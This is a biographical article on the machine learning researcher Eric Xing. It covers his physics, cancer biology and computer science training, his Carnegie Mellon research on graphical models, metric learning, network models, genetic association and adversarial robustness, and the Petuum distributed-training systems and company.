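# Eric Xing: machine learning researcher, founder of Petuum and president of MBZUAI

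## Education in physics, cancer biology and computer science, to 2004

Eric Xing is a Chinese-born American computer scientist who has been president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), in Abu Dhabi, since January 2021. Before that, Xing was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and founded the machine learning company Petuum. Xing moved into computer science from physics and cancer research, and holds two doctorates.

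Machine learning is the part of computer science in which a program gets its rules from examples instead of from a programmer. To build a model that tells two kinds of leukemia apart, for example, a learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) until the model's answers fit cases that doctors have already diagnosed. The test of the model is how often it is right about new cases.

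Much of Xing's early work relies on probabilistic graphical models. These are diagrams in which each node stands for a random variable and the links show how the variables depend on one another. Each model defines a joint probability distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of values the variables can take. This distribution is the product of functions defined on connected groups of nodes (Jordan, 2004).

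The diagram reduces the number of probabilities needed to describe a set of genes. Twenty genes, each either on or off, have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and a full table of probabilities needs nearly that many numbers. If instead each gene depends directly only on the one before it in a chain, one number describes the first gene and two describe each of the other 19, for a total of 39. This simplification is justified only if the omitted links really are absent or weak, so much of the biological work is deciding which links to draw.

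### Tsinghua and Rutgers

Xing's curriculum vitae (Xing, 2022) lists a physics degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing (1988–1993), with Jun Zhao as research adviser. Xing then moved to Rutgers University in New Jersey for a doctorate in molecular biology and biochemistry (1994–1999) under the cancer researcher Chung S. Yang. While working on the doctorate, Xing took a master's degree in computer science, also at Rutgers (1996–1998), with Casimir Kulikowski, an early developer of AI programs for medical diagnosis.

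The Rutgers thesis, *The Molecular Mechanisms of Human Esophageal Carcinogenesis* (1999), concerns squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer of the flat cells that line the esophagus. Its main finding is that these tumors have lost two safeguards against uncontrolled growth, the Rb and p53 pathways.

The Rb protein restrains cell division by binding to proteins called E2F, which switch on the genes a cell needs to copy its DNA. Rb keeps E2F inactive until growth signals release it. Another protein, p16, helps by blocking the enzymes that would inactivate Rb. The p53 protein responds to damage and other stress, and can halt division or make the cell kill itself. When a cell loses Rb, the freed E2F pushes it to divide but also tends to activate p53, which may then destroy the cell. A tumor that has lost both Rb and p53 can keep dividing without this safeguard.

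Xing, Yang and their coworkers published some of the details in journal articles in 1999. In tumors from Linxian, a Chinese county with exceptionally high rates of esophageal cancer, they often found that chemical tags on the DNA (methylation) had silenced the p16 gene, and that the neighboring p15 gene was missing altogether. They also found that loss of one copy of the Rb gene was associated with changes in the amount of Rb protein and alterations in p53. Because these are observations of human tumors, they show that the defects occur together but not which came first.

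### Thousands of genes, 72 patients

Xing began a second doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1999, with three advisers. Richard Karp, a theoretical computer scientist best known for work on which problems are computationally hard, had turned to biology. Michael Jordan works on the overlap between statistics and machine learning. Stuart Russell coauthored the standard AI textbook and would later disagree with Xing about the risks of AI.

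The early Berkeley papers deal with microarrays, small slides carrying thousands of DNA probes that measure how active each gene is in a tissue sample. One slide gives thousands of measurements, but every additional patient costs money and needs a biopsy. In *Feature Selection for High-Dimensional Genomic Microarray Data* (2001), Xing, Jordan and Karp used a well-known leukemia microarray dataset of 72 samples with 7,130 measurements each. The task was to distinguish the 47 patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia from the 25 with acute myeloid leukemia.

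Having so much data per patient makes it hard to predict new patients' diagnoses, because the known diagnoses become too easy to fit. In a space of 7,130 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always split 72 points perfectly, even if the diagnoses were assigned by flipping a coin. A perfect score on the known patients is therefore very little evidence that the boundary will classify the next patient correctly.

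The remedy was to throw most of the genes away before training the classifier, using a sequence of filters:

- A gene is more useful if its activity falls into two distinct levels, roughly "on" and "off", so Xing and colleagues fitted a two-part mixture to each gene's measurements and looked at how cleanly the parts separated.
- They then ranked genes by information gain, which is how much knowing the gene's level reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis.
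- Lastly they removed redundant genes. Two genes that rise and fall together may both rank highly, though the second adds almost nothing to the first. A "Markov blanket" filter, an idea from graphical models, drops a gene when a small group of other genes already carries what it has to offer about the diagnosis.

That procedure gives a candidate set of genes for each possible set size. They chose the size by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, testing on the rest, and repeating with different splits. Classifiers did better with the selected genes than with all 7,130. Selection also worked better than regularization, the usual alternative, which keeps every gene in the model but penalizes large weights. The test was fairly small, with only 72 patients from one dataset, and it doesn't settle which approach is better in general.

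The same year, Xing and Karp took up a harder version of the problem, in which the algorithm has to find the groups without the diagnoses. Their program, CLIFF, alternated between grouping the samples and choosing the genes that best supported the current grouping. On the same 72 leukemia samples, CLIFF came very close to the experts' division and did better than standard clustering methods that used every gene.

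### Learning a distance from examples

A deeper difficulty with clustering without labels is that there may be several reasonable answers. One could sort documents by topic or by author, for example. K-means, probably the most common clustering algorithm, assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centers, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats. The clusters depend heavily on how distance is defined, and a user who wanted documents grouped by author but got them grouped by topic had little choice but to rescale the data by hand and try again.

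Xing published *Distance Metric Learning with Application to Clustering with Side-Information* in 2002 with Jordan, Russell and Andrew Ng, who was then a doctoral student of Jordan's. The paper proposed using examples from the user to learn how to measure the distance between data points, so that similar items come out close. The user names some pairs of points that are similar and, if possible, some that are dissimilar, and the algorithm learns a distance that respects those judgments. This approach is called distance metric learning.

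The distance has the form

$$d_A(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^\top A\,(x-y)}$$

where *A* is a square matrix that the algorithm has to find. *A* must be positive semidefinite, which means that the quantity under the root is never negative. If *A* is the identity matrix, this is ordinary straight-line distance. If *A* is diagonal, each entry is a weight on one measurement. A full matrix can also weight combinations of measurements, which amounts to rotating and stretching the data before applying a ruler.

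Write *S* for the set of similar pairs and *D* for the dissimilar ones. The algorithm solves

$$\min_{A\succeq 0}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in S} d_A(x,y)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{(x,y)\in D} d_A(x,y)\ \ge\ 1.$$

The method therefore pulls similar pairs together while keeping a minimum total distance between dissimilar pairs. Without this constraint, the best answer would be *A* = 0, which puts every point in the same place. The 1 in the constraint is arbitrary, since another positive number would only change the scale. *Improving Embeddings by Flexible Exploitation of Side Information* explains that when the user supplies no dissimilar pairs, every pair not marked as similar counts as dissimilar.

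A small example shows the effect. Suppose (0,0) and (0,3) are similar, while (0,0) and (2,0) are dissimilar. Ordinary distance gets this backwards: the similar pair is 3 apart and the dissimilar pair only 2. Now let *A* be diagonal with entries *a* and *b*. The similar pair differs only in the second coordinate, so its squared distance is 9*b*. The dissimilar pair differs only in the first, so its distance is 2√*a*. Minimizing 9*b* gives *b* = 0, and the constraint 2√*a* ≥ 1 requires *a* to be at least 1/4. Taking *A* = diag(1/4, 0), the similar pair is at distance 0 and the dissimilar pair at distance 1. The algorithm has worked out that the second coordinate is irrelevant to what this user means by "similar". (Larger values of *a* would do equally well here, because the similar pair stays at distance 0.)

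The formula squares the distances in the objective but not those in the constraint. If both were squared, the problem would have a solution that projects all the data onto a single line, however many dimensions the user's judgments involved. Leaving the constraint unsquared avoids this in general and keeps the problem convex, so any solution that no neighboring matrix improves on is the best one overall. K-means has no such guarantee and can get stuck in a poor grouping.

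For a diagonal *A*, the algorithm uses Newton's method, a fast standard technique. For a full matrix, the number of entries grows with the square of the number of measurements, and Newton's method requires too much computation. The algorithm instead takes small steps that increase the objective in an equivalent version of the problem, and after each step moves *A* back to the nearest matrix that satisfies the constraints. Part of that correction is computing the matrix's eigenvalues and setting negative ones to zero, which is slow for data with thousands of measurements, such as the microarrays.

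The experiments compared ordinary K-means, K-means with the learned distance, and constrained K-means, which forces the similar pairs into the same cluster. The comparison with constrained K-means was important because it shows whether learning a distance from the examples works better than only enforcing them as constraints. Accuracy was the share of pairs that the clustering correctly put together or apart, weighted so that guessing scores about 0.5. On one artificial dataset, built so that the most visible grouping was the wrong one, plain K-means scored about 0.50 and constrained K-means about 0.51. Both scored 1 with the learned distance.

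An artificial dataset of that sort favors the method, so better evidence comes from nine real datasets in a public collection at the University of California, Irvine, covering subjects such as wine, soybean disease and proteins. Xing and colleagues tested each with a small and a larger set of similar pairs, and the learned distance improved the clustering on almost all of them. Clustering also improved for points that appeared in none of the user's pairs, which forcing pairs together cannot achieve by itself.

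*Professor Eric Xing*, MBZUAI's official biography, calls this "pioneering work". Although the university is describing its own president, other researchers' papers support the description. Later methods kept the matrix *A* but changed what it was optimized for, for example to make nearest-neighbor classification more accurate, speed up the computation, or give different clusters their own distances.

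### The Berkeley thesis: motifs and haplotypes

In his second thesis, *Probabilistic Graphical Models and Algorithms for Genomic Analysis* (2004), Xing returned to biology and addressed two problems in which the thing of interest cannot be observed directly.

Xing's thesis dealt partly with finding motifs, short patterns in DNA where proteins attach to turn genes on and off. Motifs are hard to spot because their copies vary. Nearly every copy may have an A at one position, while another position can hold any letter. Biologists usually describe a motif by giving the probabilities of A, C, G and T at each position, and older search programs treated the positions as unrelated. In real motifs, though, the positions that vary little tend to be next to each other, because that is where the protein grips the DNA. With Jordan, Karp and Russell, Xing built this pattern into a graphical model in 2002.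 A hidden variable at each position indicates its type (for example, whether it varies a little or a lot) and depends on the variable before it. After training on known motifs, the model detected motifs in DNA more reliably and was better at rejecting patterns that recur by chance. The thesis combined it with another model of how motifs are spread along a stretch of DNA, so that one could be changed without redesigning the other.

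The other problem is inferring haplotypes. A person has two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and a haplotype is the sequence of variants along a single copy. Standard laboratory tests read both copies at once and don't show which variants are on the same copy. If someone has A and G at one site and C and T at another, the two copies could be AC and GT, or AT and GC. Each further site where the copies differ doubles the number of possible pairs, so ten such sites allow 512. Haplotypes help researchers trace genes that contribute to disease because variants on the same copy are inherited together.

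The problem is solvable because people in a population share ancestors, so the same haplotypes recur. An explanation that uses a few common haplotypes is more plausible than one that requires new ones for everybody. Earlier statistical methods often had to fix the number of haplotypes or work around not knowing it. Xing, with Jordan and Roded Sharan, used a Dirichlet process, a probability model that lets the number grow with the data. After *n* haplotypes, the next one comes from a new founder with probability α/(*n*+α), where α is a setting, and otherwise from an existing founder, with common founders more likely. With α = 1 and nine haplotypes seen, the chance of a new founder is one in ten. The model also allows for mutations and laboratory errors, so that one misread letter doesn't count as a new founder.

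Exact calculation in models like these is usually infeasible because the hidden variables affect one another in too many combinations. The thesis also develops an approximation for such cases, called generalized mean field inference. It divides the model's variables into clusters, calculates exactly within each cluster, and replaces the influence of neighboring clusters with their average effect. It repeats these steps until the results stop changing. Larger clusters make the approximation more accurate but take longer to compute. The method applies to graphical models in general, including those unrelated to DNA. Xing brought it to Carnegie Mellon, where he became an assistant professor on September 1, 2004.

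## The SAILING Lab and research at Carnegie Mellon, from 2004

According to Currin's *For Eric Xing, Purpose Should Drive Intelligence* (2025), the computer scientist Jeannette Wing, later head of research at Columbia University, recruited Xing to Carnegie Mellon. It was Xing's first faculty post. The same year, Xing founded the SAILING Lab (Statistical Artificial Intelligence and Integrative Genomics), a research group that studies learning, reasoning and decision-making in "artificial, biological, and social systems", according to its website.

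Most of Xing's early funding at Carnegie Mellon was for biology. The first grants his 2022 CV lists after the move paid for work on protein data (2004) and on models of genetic variation (2005), the latter continuing his haplotype research from Berkeley. Carnegie Mellon's profile *Eric Xing* also mentions gene regulation, population genetics and the development of cancer.

The lab worked on more than genomics from the start. In 2005 Xing was already publishing on matching images with text and on grouping words for machine translation. The same statistical methods often worked for these problems and for genomics. For example, a model that treats a person's genome as a mixture of ancestral populations can, with small changes, treat a document as a mixture of topics. By the mid-2010s the lab also worked on computer vision, language and the training of very large models across many machines.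 It kept its genetics grants throughout.

### Networks whose members belong to several groups

One of Xing's best-known papers, *Mixed Membership Stochastic Blockmodels* (Airoldi, Blei and colleagues, 2008), also uses mixtures. It introduced a statistical model of a network in which each member can belong to several groups in different proportions. Xing's coauthors were Edoardo Airoldi, a former Carnegie Mellon doctoral student whose thesis committee had included Xing; David Blei, then at Princeton, who had studied under Jordan at Berkeley; and Stephen Fienberg, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon.

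The older stochastic blockmodel puts every member of a network in exactly one group, and the chance of a link between two members depends only on their groups. This is a poor description of a protein that does one job with some partners and a different job with others. The new model lets the group vary with the partner. In a preprint, Airoldi, Blei and colleagues (2007) set it out as a procedure for generating a network:

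1. Each member draws a set of group proportions, such as 70% group 1 and 30% group 2. The draw comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that add up to 1.
2. For each pair of members, each side draws a role from its own proportions. The draw is fresh for every pair, so someone can act as a member of group 1 with one partner and of group 2 with the next.
3. A matrix *B* holds one probability for each combination of groups. The entry for the two roles is the chance of a link.

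If π_p and π_q are the two members' proportions, averaging over the possible roles gives

$$P(\text{link from } p \text{ to } q)=\pi_p^\top B\,\pi_q .$$

Suppose there are two groups, with

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad \pi_p=(0.7,\,0.3),\qquad \pi_q=(0.2,\,0.8).$$

| Role of *p* | Role of *q* | Chance of these roles | Chance of a link, given the roles | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
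| Group 1 | Group 1 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.126 |
| Group 1 | Group 2 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| Group 2 | Group 1 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Group 2 | Group 2 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.192 |
| | | | **Total** | **0.380** |

The older model would have to put *p* in group 1 and *q* in group 2, giving the pair only a 0.1 chance of a link. Here about half of the 0.38 comes from the case where both act as members of group 2, even though *p* belongs mainly to group 1.

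Researchers see only the links and must infer the proportions and *B* from them. Exact calculation is infeasible here too, so Airoldi and colleagues used a mean field approximation related to the one in Xing's Berkeley thesis. The standard version keeps estimated roles for all pairs in memory, and it often failed to converge in their experiments. They instead processed one pair at a time, updating the proportions as they went. For 871 proteins and 50 groups, this reduces storage from about 76 million numbers to fewer than 44,000.

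The first test was fairly easy because the group was small and the answer was well known. It used a 1968 study by Samuel Sampson, who had spent months among 18 novices in a New England monastery and asked each of them whom they liked, esteemed and so on. Sampson described three factions (the "loyal opposition", the "young turks" and the "outcasts") and three waverers who took no side. Using only the novices' answers, the model found three groups, each dominated by one of Sampson's factions. It gave split memberships to two of the waverers, Ramuald and Victor, but missed the third, Amand. Amand's divided loyalties did appear when Airoldi and colleagues analyzed relations such as influence and esteem separately, so combining the answers into one network had lost some information.

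They also tried the model on friendships among 69 school students. It found six groups that mostly matched the six grades. It placed 63 students in the group corresponding to their grade, while a simpler blockmodel placed 58. Few students had mixed memberships.

The yeast data were a harder case, a network of hand-checked interactions among 871 proteins with an average of 2.4 known functions each. Airoldi and colleagues tried up to 225 groups and found that 50 predicted held-out data well. Yeast protein complexes average about five members, so one group per complex would have meant roughly 175 groups. The model was therefore probably picking up something broader. The interactions it rated most likely more often linked proteins with a shared function than those in the original collection did, but they covered fewer such pairs. This suggests the model could help clean up noisier laboratory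 data. An earlier analysis with 15 groups could predict only four of 15 broad categories of function.

One limitation is that the model doesn't readily produce hubs, which are members with far more links than the others. An early version won the John Van Ryzin Award at a 2006 biometrics meeting, and a much later statistics paper, *A Useful Criterion on Studying Consistent Estimation in Community Detection*, still treats the model as a popular one for overlapping groups. Researchers have also adapted it to data that aren't social or biological networks. For example, *Interplay between children's cognitive profiles and within-school social interactions is nuanced* links about 5,000 students in Catalonia to the tasks they attempted, and infers overlapping groups of students and of tasks from the scores.

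### Linking genetic variants to related traits

In genetics, the lab worked partly on finding which DNA variants affect which traits. The usual approach tests each variant against each trait separately. But diseases such as asthma involve dozens of related measurements, and a variant with a weak effect on several of them can go undetected in every test.

Kim and Xing (2009), in *Statistical Estimation of Correlated Genome Associations to a Quantitative Trait Network*, proposed analyzing the traits together. Seyoung Kim was then a postdoctoral researcher in the lab. Their method, the graph-guided fused lasso, begins by drawing a network that connects strongly correlated traits, and then estimates all the effects at once by solving

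$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_k \lVert y_k-X\beta_k\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{j,k}|\beta_{jk}|+\gamma\sum_{(m,l)\in E} f(r_{ml})\sum_j\bigl|\beta_{jm}-\operatorname{sign}(r_{ml})\,\beta_{jl}\bigr| .$$

Here *X* holds the patients' variants, *y_k* holds their measurements for trait *k*, and β_jk is the effect of variant *j* on that trait. The first term measures how badly the effects fit the data. The second is the lasso, a standard penalty that pushes most effects to exactly zero. The third is new, and applies to each connected pair of traits in the network *E*. It penalizes differences between a variant's effects on the two traits, more heavily if their correlation *r* is strong. For negatively correlated traits, it favors opposite effects. For example, if a variant's effects on two positively correlated traits are 0.5 and 0.1, the lasso penalty is the same as for 0.3 and 0.3, but the third term penalizes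 only the first combination.

In simulations, the method found more of the true associations, with fewer false positives, than methods that treated the traits separately. A version without the weights *f*(*r*) sometimes did worse than the plain lasso, because it forced together effects on weakly related traits.

Kim and Xing then analyzed data from 543 asthma patients, covering 53 traits and 34 variants in or near *IL-4R*, a gene that earlier research had connected to severe asthma. They confirmed a known association between one variant, Q551R, and a group of lung-function measurements, and suggested that two more variants might affect the same measurements, which later studies would need to check. The analysis covered only one gene. The method took about 20 minutes for 100 variants and 250 traits, so a search of the whole genome would have had to proceed in sections.

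*Tree-guided group lasso for multi-response regression with structured sparsity* (Kim and Xing, 2009) presents a related method that arranges the traits in a tree instead of a network. The lab applied the network version to gene regulation in yeast in 2013. In 2014, *GWAS in a Box* presented GenAMap, a program that lets geneticists run such analyses and inspect the results visually.

### Robustness and accuracy

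By the late 2010s much of Xing's research had no connection with biology. Some of it concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. A change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel an image. Training on altered images helps prevent this, but tends to make the network less accurate on ordinary ones.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two sources of error. Hongyang Zhang was at Carnegie Mellon, and Jordan was again a coauthor. A classifier's robust error is the share of inputs that it gets wrong or that an attacker could make it get wrong with a small change. It is the sum of

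- natural error, the share it gets wrong without any interference, and
- boundary error, the share it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that a small change would push them across.

Reducing a classifier's natural error can increase its robust error, and vice versa. For example, if a line is divided into very narrow stripes, alternately positive and negative, a classifier that follows the stripes perfectly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is near a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but small changes to the input can't change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

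Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error. The first term rewards correct answers on the original inputs. For the second, the method searches near each input for the change that most alters the network's output, and penalizes the difference in output. An adjustable weight sets how much the second term counts.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.3% to 81.7%. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the same change lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only a quarter of a percentage point. With a larger network, TRADES reached 56.6% under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.0% for the leading earlier defense, though its accuracy on unaltered images was about two points lower. The method also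 won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) built on TRADES by combining it with additional unlabeled examples in an attempt to lose less accuracy. The 2019 scores may overstate robustness, because accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper limit on a network's true robustness, and a better attack may succeed where the first one failed. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines cases in which tests make networks trained with TRADES look more robust than they are.

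### Students, collaborators and appointments

Xing's CV lists more than 400 papers, nearly all with coauthors. Other frequent collaborators included Noah Smith on language, Christos Faloutsos on data mining and Jeff Schneider on machine learning. Xing worked with Li Fei-Fei on Object Bank (2010), a way of representing images for scene recognition.

Many former members of the lab became professors, and others went to technology companies or to Petuum:

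| Name | Role and year of leaving | Post in Xing's 2022 CV |
|---|---|---|
| Amr Ahmed | Student, 2011 | Google |
| Le Song | Postdoc, 2011 | Georgia Tech |
| Jun Zhu | Postdoc, 2011 | Tsinghua University |
| Jacob Eisenstein | Postdoc, 2012 | Georgia Tech |
| Mladen Kolar | Student, 2013 | University of Chicago |
| Gunhee Kim | Student, 2013 | Seoul National University |
| Qirong Ho | Student, 2014 | Petuum (chief technology officer) |
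| Andrew Wilson | Postdoc, 2016 | Cornell University |
| Pengtao Xie | Student, 2018 | University of California, San Diego |
| Mrinmaya Sachan | Student, 2019 | ETH Zurich |
| Zhiting Hu | Student, 2020 | University of California, San Diego |
| Aurick Qiao | Student, 2021 | Petuum (chief executive) |

Some of these posts were already out of date in 2022. Ahmed won the dissertation prize of KDD, a leading data mining conference, in 2012. Kim won it in 2014, and Ho was runner-up in 2015.

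Xing became an associate professor in 2009, received tenure in 2011 and became a full professor in 2014. From August 2010 to August 2011 he held visiting posts in Stanford's statistics department and at Facebook. In March 2015 he became founding director of the Center for Machine Learning and Health, part of an alliance between Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pittsburgh and the hospital group UPMC to apply their combined data to health care. He held that post until July 2016, when he became the machine learning department's associate head for research.

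Xing also helped run the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. He helped oversee the selection of papers as program co-chair in 2014 and was responsible for the whole conference as general chair in 2019.

### Research honors

Xing's early awards were mostly grants for promising researchers. In 2006, a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation provided $1.3 million for research on how gene regulation evolves. His 2008 Sloan Research Fellowship was for computer science in general. In 2010, he received the Air Force's Young Investigator award and a $600,000 Air Force grant to analyze social networks as they change.

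Xing's later honors are fellowships of professional societies:

- **Artificial intelligence:** The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) elected Xing in 2016.
- **Algorithms and systems:** The engineering society IEEE chose Xing for "contributions to machine learning algorithms and systems". The IEEE Computer Society announced this in 2018 for the class of 2019, which is why sources give both years. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) followed in 2022, citing "contributions to algorithms, architectures, and applications in machine learning".
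- **Statistics:** Xing was one of 48 new fellows of the American Statistical Association (ASA) in 2022, as MBZUAI's *Xing honored for pioneering machine learning research* reports. The ASA's general criterion is "outstanding contributions to statistical science". The Institute of Mathematical Statistics (IMS) elected Xing in 2023 for work in statistics and machine learning, and also for entrepreneurship and education in AI.
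- **Biology:** The International Society for Computational Biology (ISCB) elected Xing in 2026, 25 years after the first microarray papers.

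## Petuum, from research software to company, from 2013

By the early 2010s, some models and datasets had become too large for a single machine, so researchers split the training across many. Each machine, or worker, uses part of the data to calculate changes to the model's parameters, then shares those changes with the others. In the simplest arrangement, all the workers wait at the end of each step for the slowest to finish. This is safe but wastes time, because one slow machine or a congested network delays all the workers. If workers instead never wait, one may calculate its changes from parameters that are badly out of date, and those changes can undo the others' progress.

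In 2013 the SAILING Lab and computer systems specialists at Carnegie Mellon and Intel proposed a compromise that let workers run ahead of one another, but only up to a fixed limit. Qirong Ho, Cipar and colleagues described it in *More Effective Distributed ML via a Stale Synchronous Parallel Parameter Server*. Ho was one of Xing's doctoral students.

### The stale synchronous parallel rule

A parameter server is shared storage for a model's parameters, which many machines read and update during training. The updates are additions ("add 0.02 to parameter 7"), so the total doesn't depend on the order they arrive in. Each machine also keeps a local copy of the parameters, which it can read much faster than the server's copy.

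The stale synchronous parallel rule lets machines train on slightly out-of-date parameters. The user picks a limit *s*, and the fastest worker may be at most *s* steps ahead of the slowest. Suppose *s* = 3 and the slowest worker is at step 10. The fastest may reach step 13 and must then wait for the slowest to get to step 11. At step 13, a worker always has all of its own earlier updates and everyone else's up to step 9, and it may have some of the others' later updates. Setting *s* = 0 gives full synchronization.

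The rule also helps slow workers catch up. A worker contacts the server only when its local copy is too old. The slowest worker has to do this just once every *s* steps, while a fast worker that keeps reaching the limit may have to do it at every step.

Ho and colleagues proved that training still converges under this rule, given certain assumptions. The training method must be stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small way in the direction that reduces the error on a sample of the data. The error *f* must be an average of *T* convex functions *f_t*, one for each update. *L* limits how steep these functions can be, *F* limits how far apart two settings of the parameters can be, and the size of the updates must shrink in proportion to 1/√*t*. With *P* workers, the guarantee is

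$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\tilde{x}_t)-f(x^*)\ \le\ 4FL\sqrt{\frac{2(s+1)P}{T}}$$

where *x̃_t* is the possibly stale set of parameters behind update *t*, and *x\** is the best possible set. The left side is how much worse than the best the workers did on average, and it goes to zero as the number of updates grows.

This works because the limit on staleness also limits how wrong a worker's view can be. Compared with a copy that has every update in order, a worker's view has at most 2*s*(*P* − 1) updates missing or extra. For eight workers and *s* = 3 that is 42, however long the training lasts. Each update gets smaller as training goes on, so the effect of 42 missing or extra ones fades. With no limit, a very slow worker could keep falling behind, and the number of missing updates could grow as fast as their size shrinks.

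Raising the staleness limit *s* from 0 to 3 doubles the bound, and bringing it back down takes four times as many updates. The bound is a worst case, but it shows that the method helps only if workers use the time they save to complete enough additional steps.

In the experiments they usually did. Ho and colleagues tried three tasks:

- finding 100 topics in New York Times articles containing 100 million words
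- predicting movie ratings from 100 million Netflix ratings
- fitting a lasso regression to artificial data with 400,000 features

They used 8 to 32 machines for the first two tasks and 16 for the third. The new rule reached a given solution quality faster than full synchronization, by up to several times, in every case except the topic model on eight machines. It also beat running with no waiting at all, which they didn't test on the lasso. The advantage grew with more machines and smaller batches of data, because both mean more communication. In the most demanding topic-model test, with 32 machines, full synchronization spent six times as long on communication as on computation. With *s* = 32, communication and computation took about equally long.

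The best limit varied a lot. For the topic model, it was 2 on eight machines, 4 on 32 machines, and 32 on the same number of machines with smaller batches. Ho and colleagues had no automatic way to choose it. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover any of the three tasks, because the ratings problem isn't convex and the other two used different training methods. The experiments are therefore the main evidence that the rule works there. Parameter servers already existed, and companies had used stale parameters informally, so the new contribution was mostly the limit, the proof and a working system.

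### The Petuum platform

The lab built this parameter server into a larger open-source system called Petuum. In *Petuum* (2013, expanded by May 2015), Xing, Ho and colleagues added a scheduler for dividing up the model as well as the data. When a model has too many parameters for every worker to update all of them, each worker can update a subset. This is difficult because parameters often depend on one another.

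Suppose two features in a regression are identical and their weights should add up to 1. Two workers each take one feature, start its weight from 0, and set it to 1, which makes the total 2. Each worker then computes its weight again, given that the other's is now 1, and sets its own back to 0. They can repeat this forever, whereas a single machine updating one weight at a time would finish in one step.

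Petuum's scheduler avoids this by checking correlations and handing out only nearly independent parameters. It also prioritizes parameters that are still changing. In a lasso regression, most weights settle at zero early, so the scheduler concentrates on the larger ones.

The tests compared Petuum with other systems and with programs for a single machine:

| Task | Data | Machines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
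| Topic modeling | 3.9 million Wikipedia abstracts | 128 | Nearly 6 times as fast as YahooLDA |
| Predicting ratings | Netflix ratings | 10 | Twice as fast as Spark; GraphLab ran out of memory |
| Classifying images with a neural network | 250,000 ImageNet photographs | 4 | 3.1 times as fast as the original program on one machine |
| Distance metric learning | 1 million ImageNet photographs | 4 | 3.8 times as fast as Xing's 2002 method on one machine |

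The developers took these measurements themselves. The last two rows mostly show that Petuum ran nearly four times as fast on four machines as on one, which is a good result but doesn't show how it compared with rival systems. Xing and colleagues aimed Petuum at clusters of 10 to 100 machines. It couldn't yet recover automatically when a machine failed, an ability they considered necessary for clusters of more than 1,000.

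The neural network test needed only about 600 additional lines of code in Caffe, then a popular deep learning program. *Strategies and Principles of Distributed Machine Learning on Big Data* (2015) describes the resulting system, Poseidon, which let Caffe users train on graphics processors (GPUs) in many machines without learning a new tool.

### Pollux

Later work dealt with sharing a cluster among many training jobs. Users usually had to say in advance how many GPUs a job needed and how many examples it should process per update (the batch size). These choices affect each other because more GPUs are useful only with larger batches, but a model usually learns less from each example when batches are larger.

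Qiao, Choe and colleagues (2020), in *Pollux*, combined the two effects in a measure they called goodput, which is the number of examples processed per second multiplied by the efficiency of each example. If *M*₀ is the user's original batch size and *M* the new one, the efficiency is

$$\frac{\varphi+M_0}{\varphi+M}$$

where φ measures how noisy the updates are. Say *M*₀ = 100, *M* = 1,100 and φ = 900. The efficiency is 1,000/2,000, or 0.5, so if additional GPUs raise the speed from 1,000 to 6,000 examples per second, goodput rises only to 3,000. Noise tends to grow during training, often by a factor of ten or more. With φ = 9,000, the efficiency is about 0.9 and goodput about 5,400. The same GPUs are therefore worth more to this job later on. Pollux estimates φ while each job runs, and keeps reassigning GPUs and adjusting batch sizes across the cluster.

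In a test on 64 GPUs with 160 jobs, the average job took 0.76 hours under Pollux, 37% less than under Tiresias (1.2 hours) and 50% less than under Optimus (1.5 hours), even though Qiao and colleagues had carefully tuned the jobs for those two leading schedulers. With settings closer to what ordinary users choose, the reduction was over 70%. The researchers took the timing and size of the jobs from a Microsoft cluster's records, which didn't identify the models being trained, so they substituted six of their own choosing. USENIX's *OSDI '21 Technical Sessions* (2021) lists Pollux among the best papers at OSDI, a leading conference on computer systems.

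Pollux already used synchronous training without a parameter server. GPUs averaged their updates directly with one another, a method called all-reduce. Developers of large models today mostly do something similar, splitting both the data and the model over thousands of closely connected processors and synchronizing at each update. Splitting the model is still essential, but the stale synchronous rule is no longer the usual way to train large models.

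### The company

Petuum became a company in Pittsburgh in July 2016. Xing founded it with Ho and Ning Li, and was both chief executive and chief scientist, as Spice (2017) reported in *CMU Spinoff Petuum Receives $93M in New Round of Funding*. Xing's official biography at MBZUAI calls him "founder", but "co-founder", used by GeekWire, which interviewed him in 2018, is more accurate.

Petuum raised $93 million in October 2017 in a round led by a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, bringing its total funding to $108 million. According to IEEE Entrepreneurship, it was the largest investment announced by a Pittsburgh company that year. The total was "over $120 million" according to the announcement of Xing's MBZUAI appointment, which Zawya carried in November 2020, but company directories still list $108 million.

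Xing told GeekWire that Petuum wanted to be "the ARM or VMware of AI". ARM and VMware supply chip designs and software that many other companies build on. Petuum similarly planned to sell general building blocks that businesses without AI expertise could run on their own hardware. It had 70 employees and planned to have 200 by the end of 2018. In February 2018 it opened a second office, in Sunnyvale, California, but kept Pittsburgh as its engineering base, as reported in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *AI startup Petuum opening Silicon Valley office following a $93M SoftBank investment* (2018).

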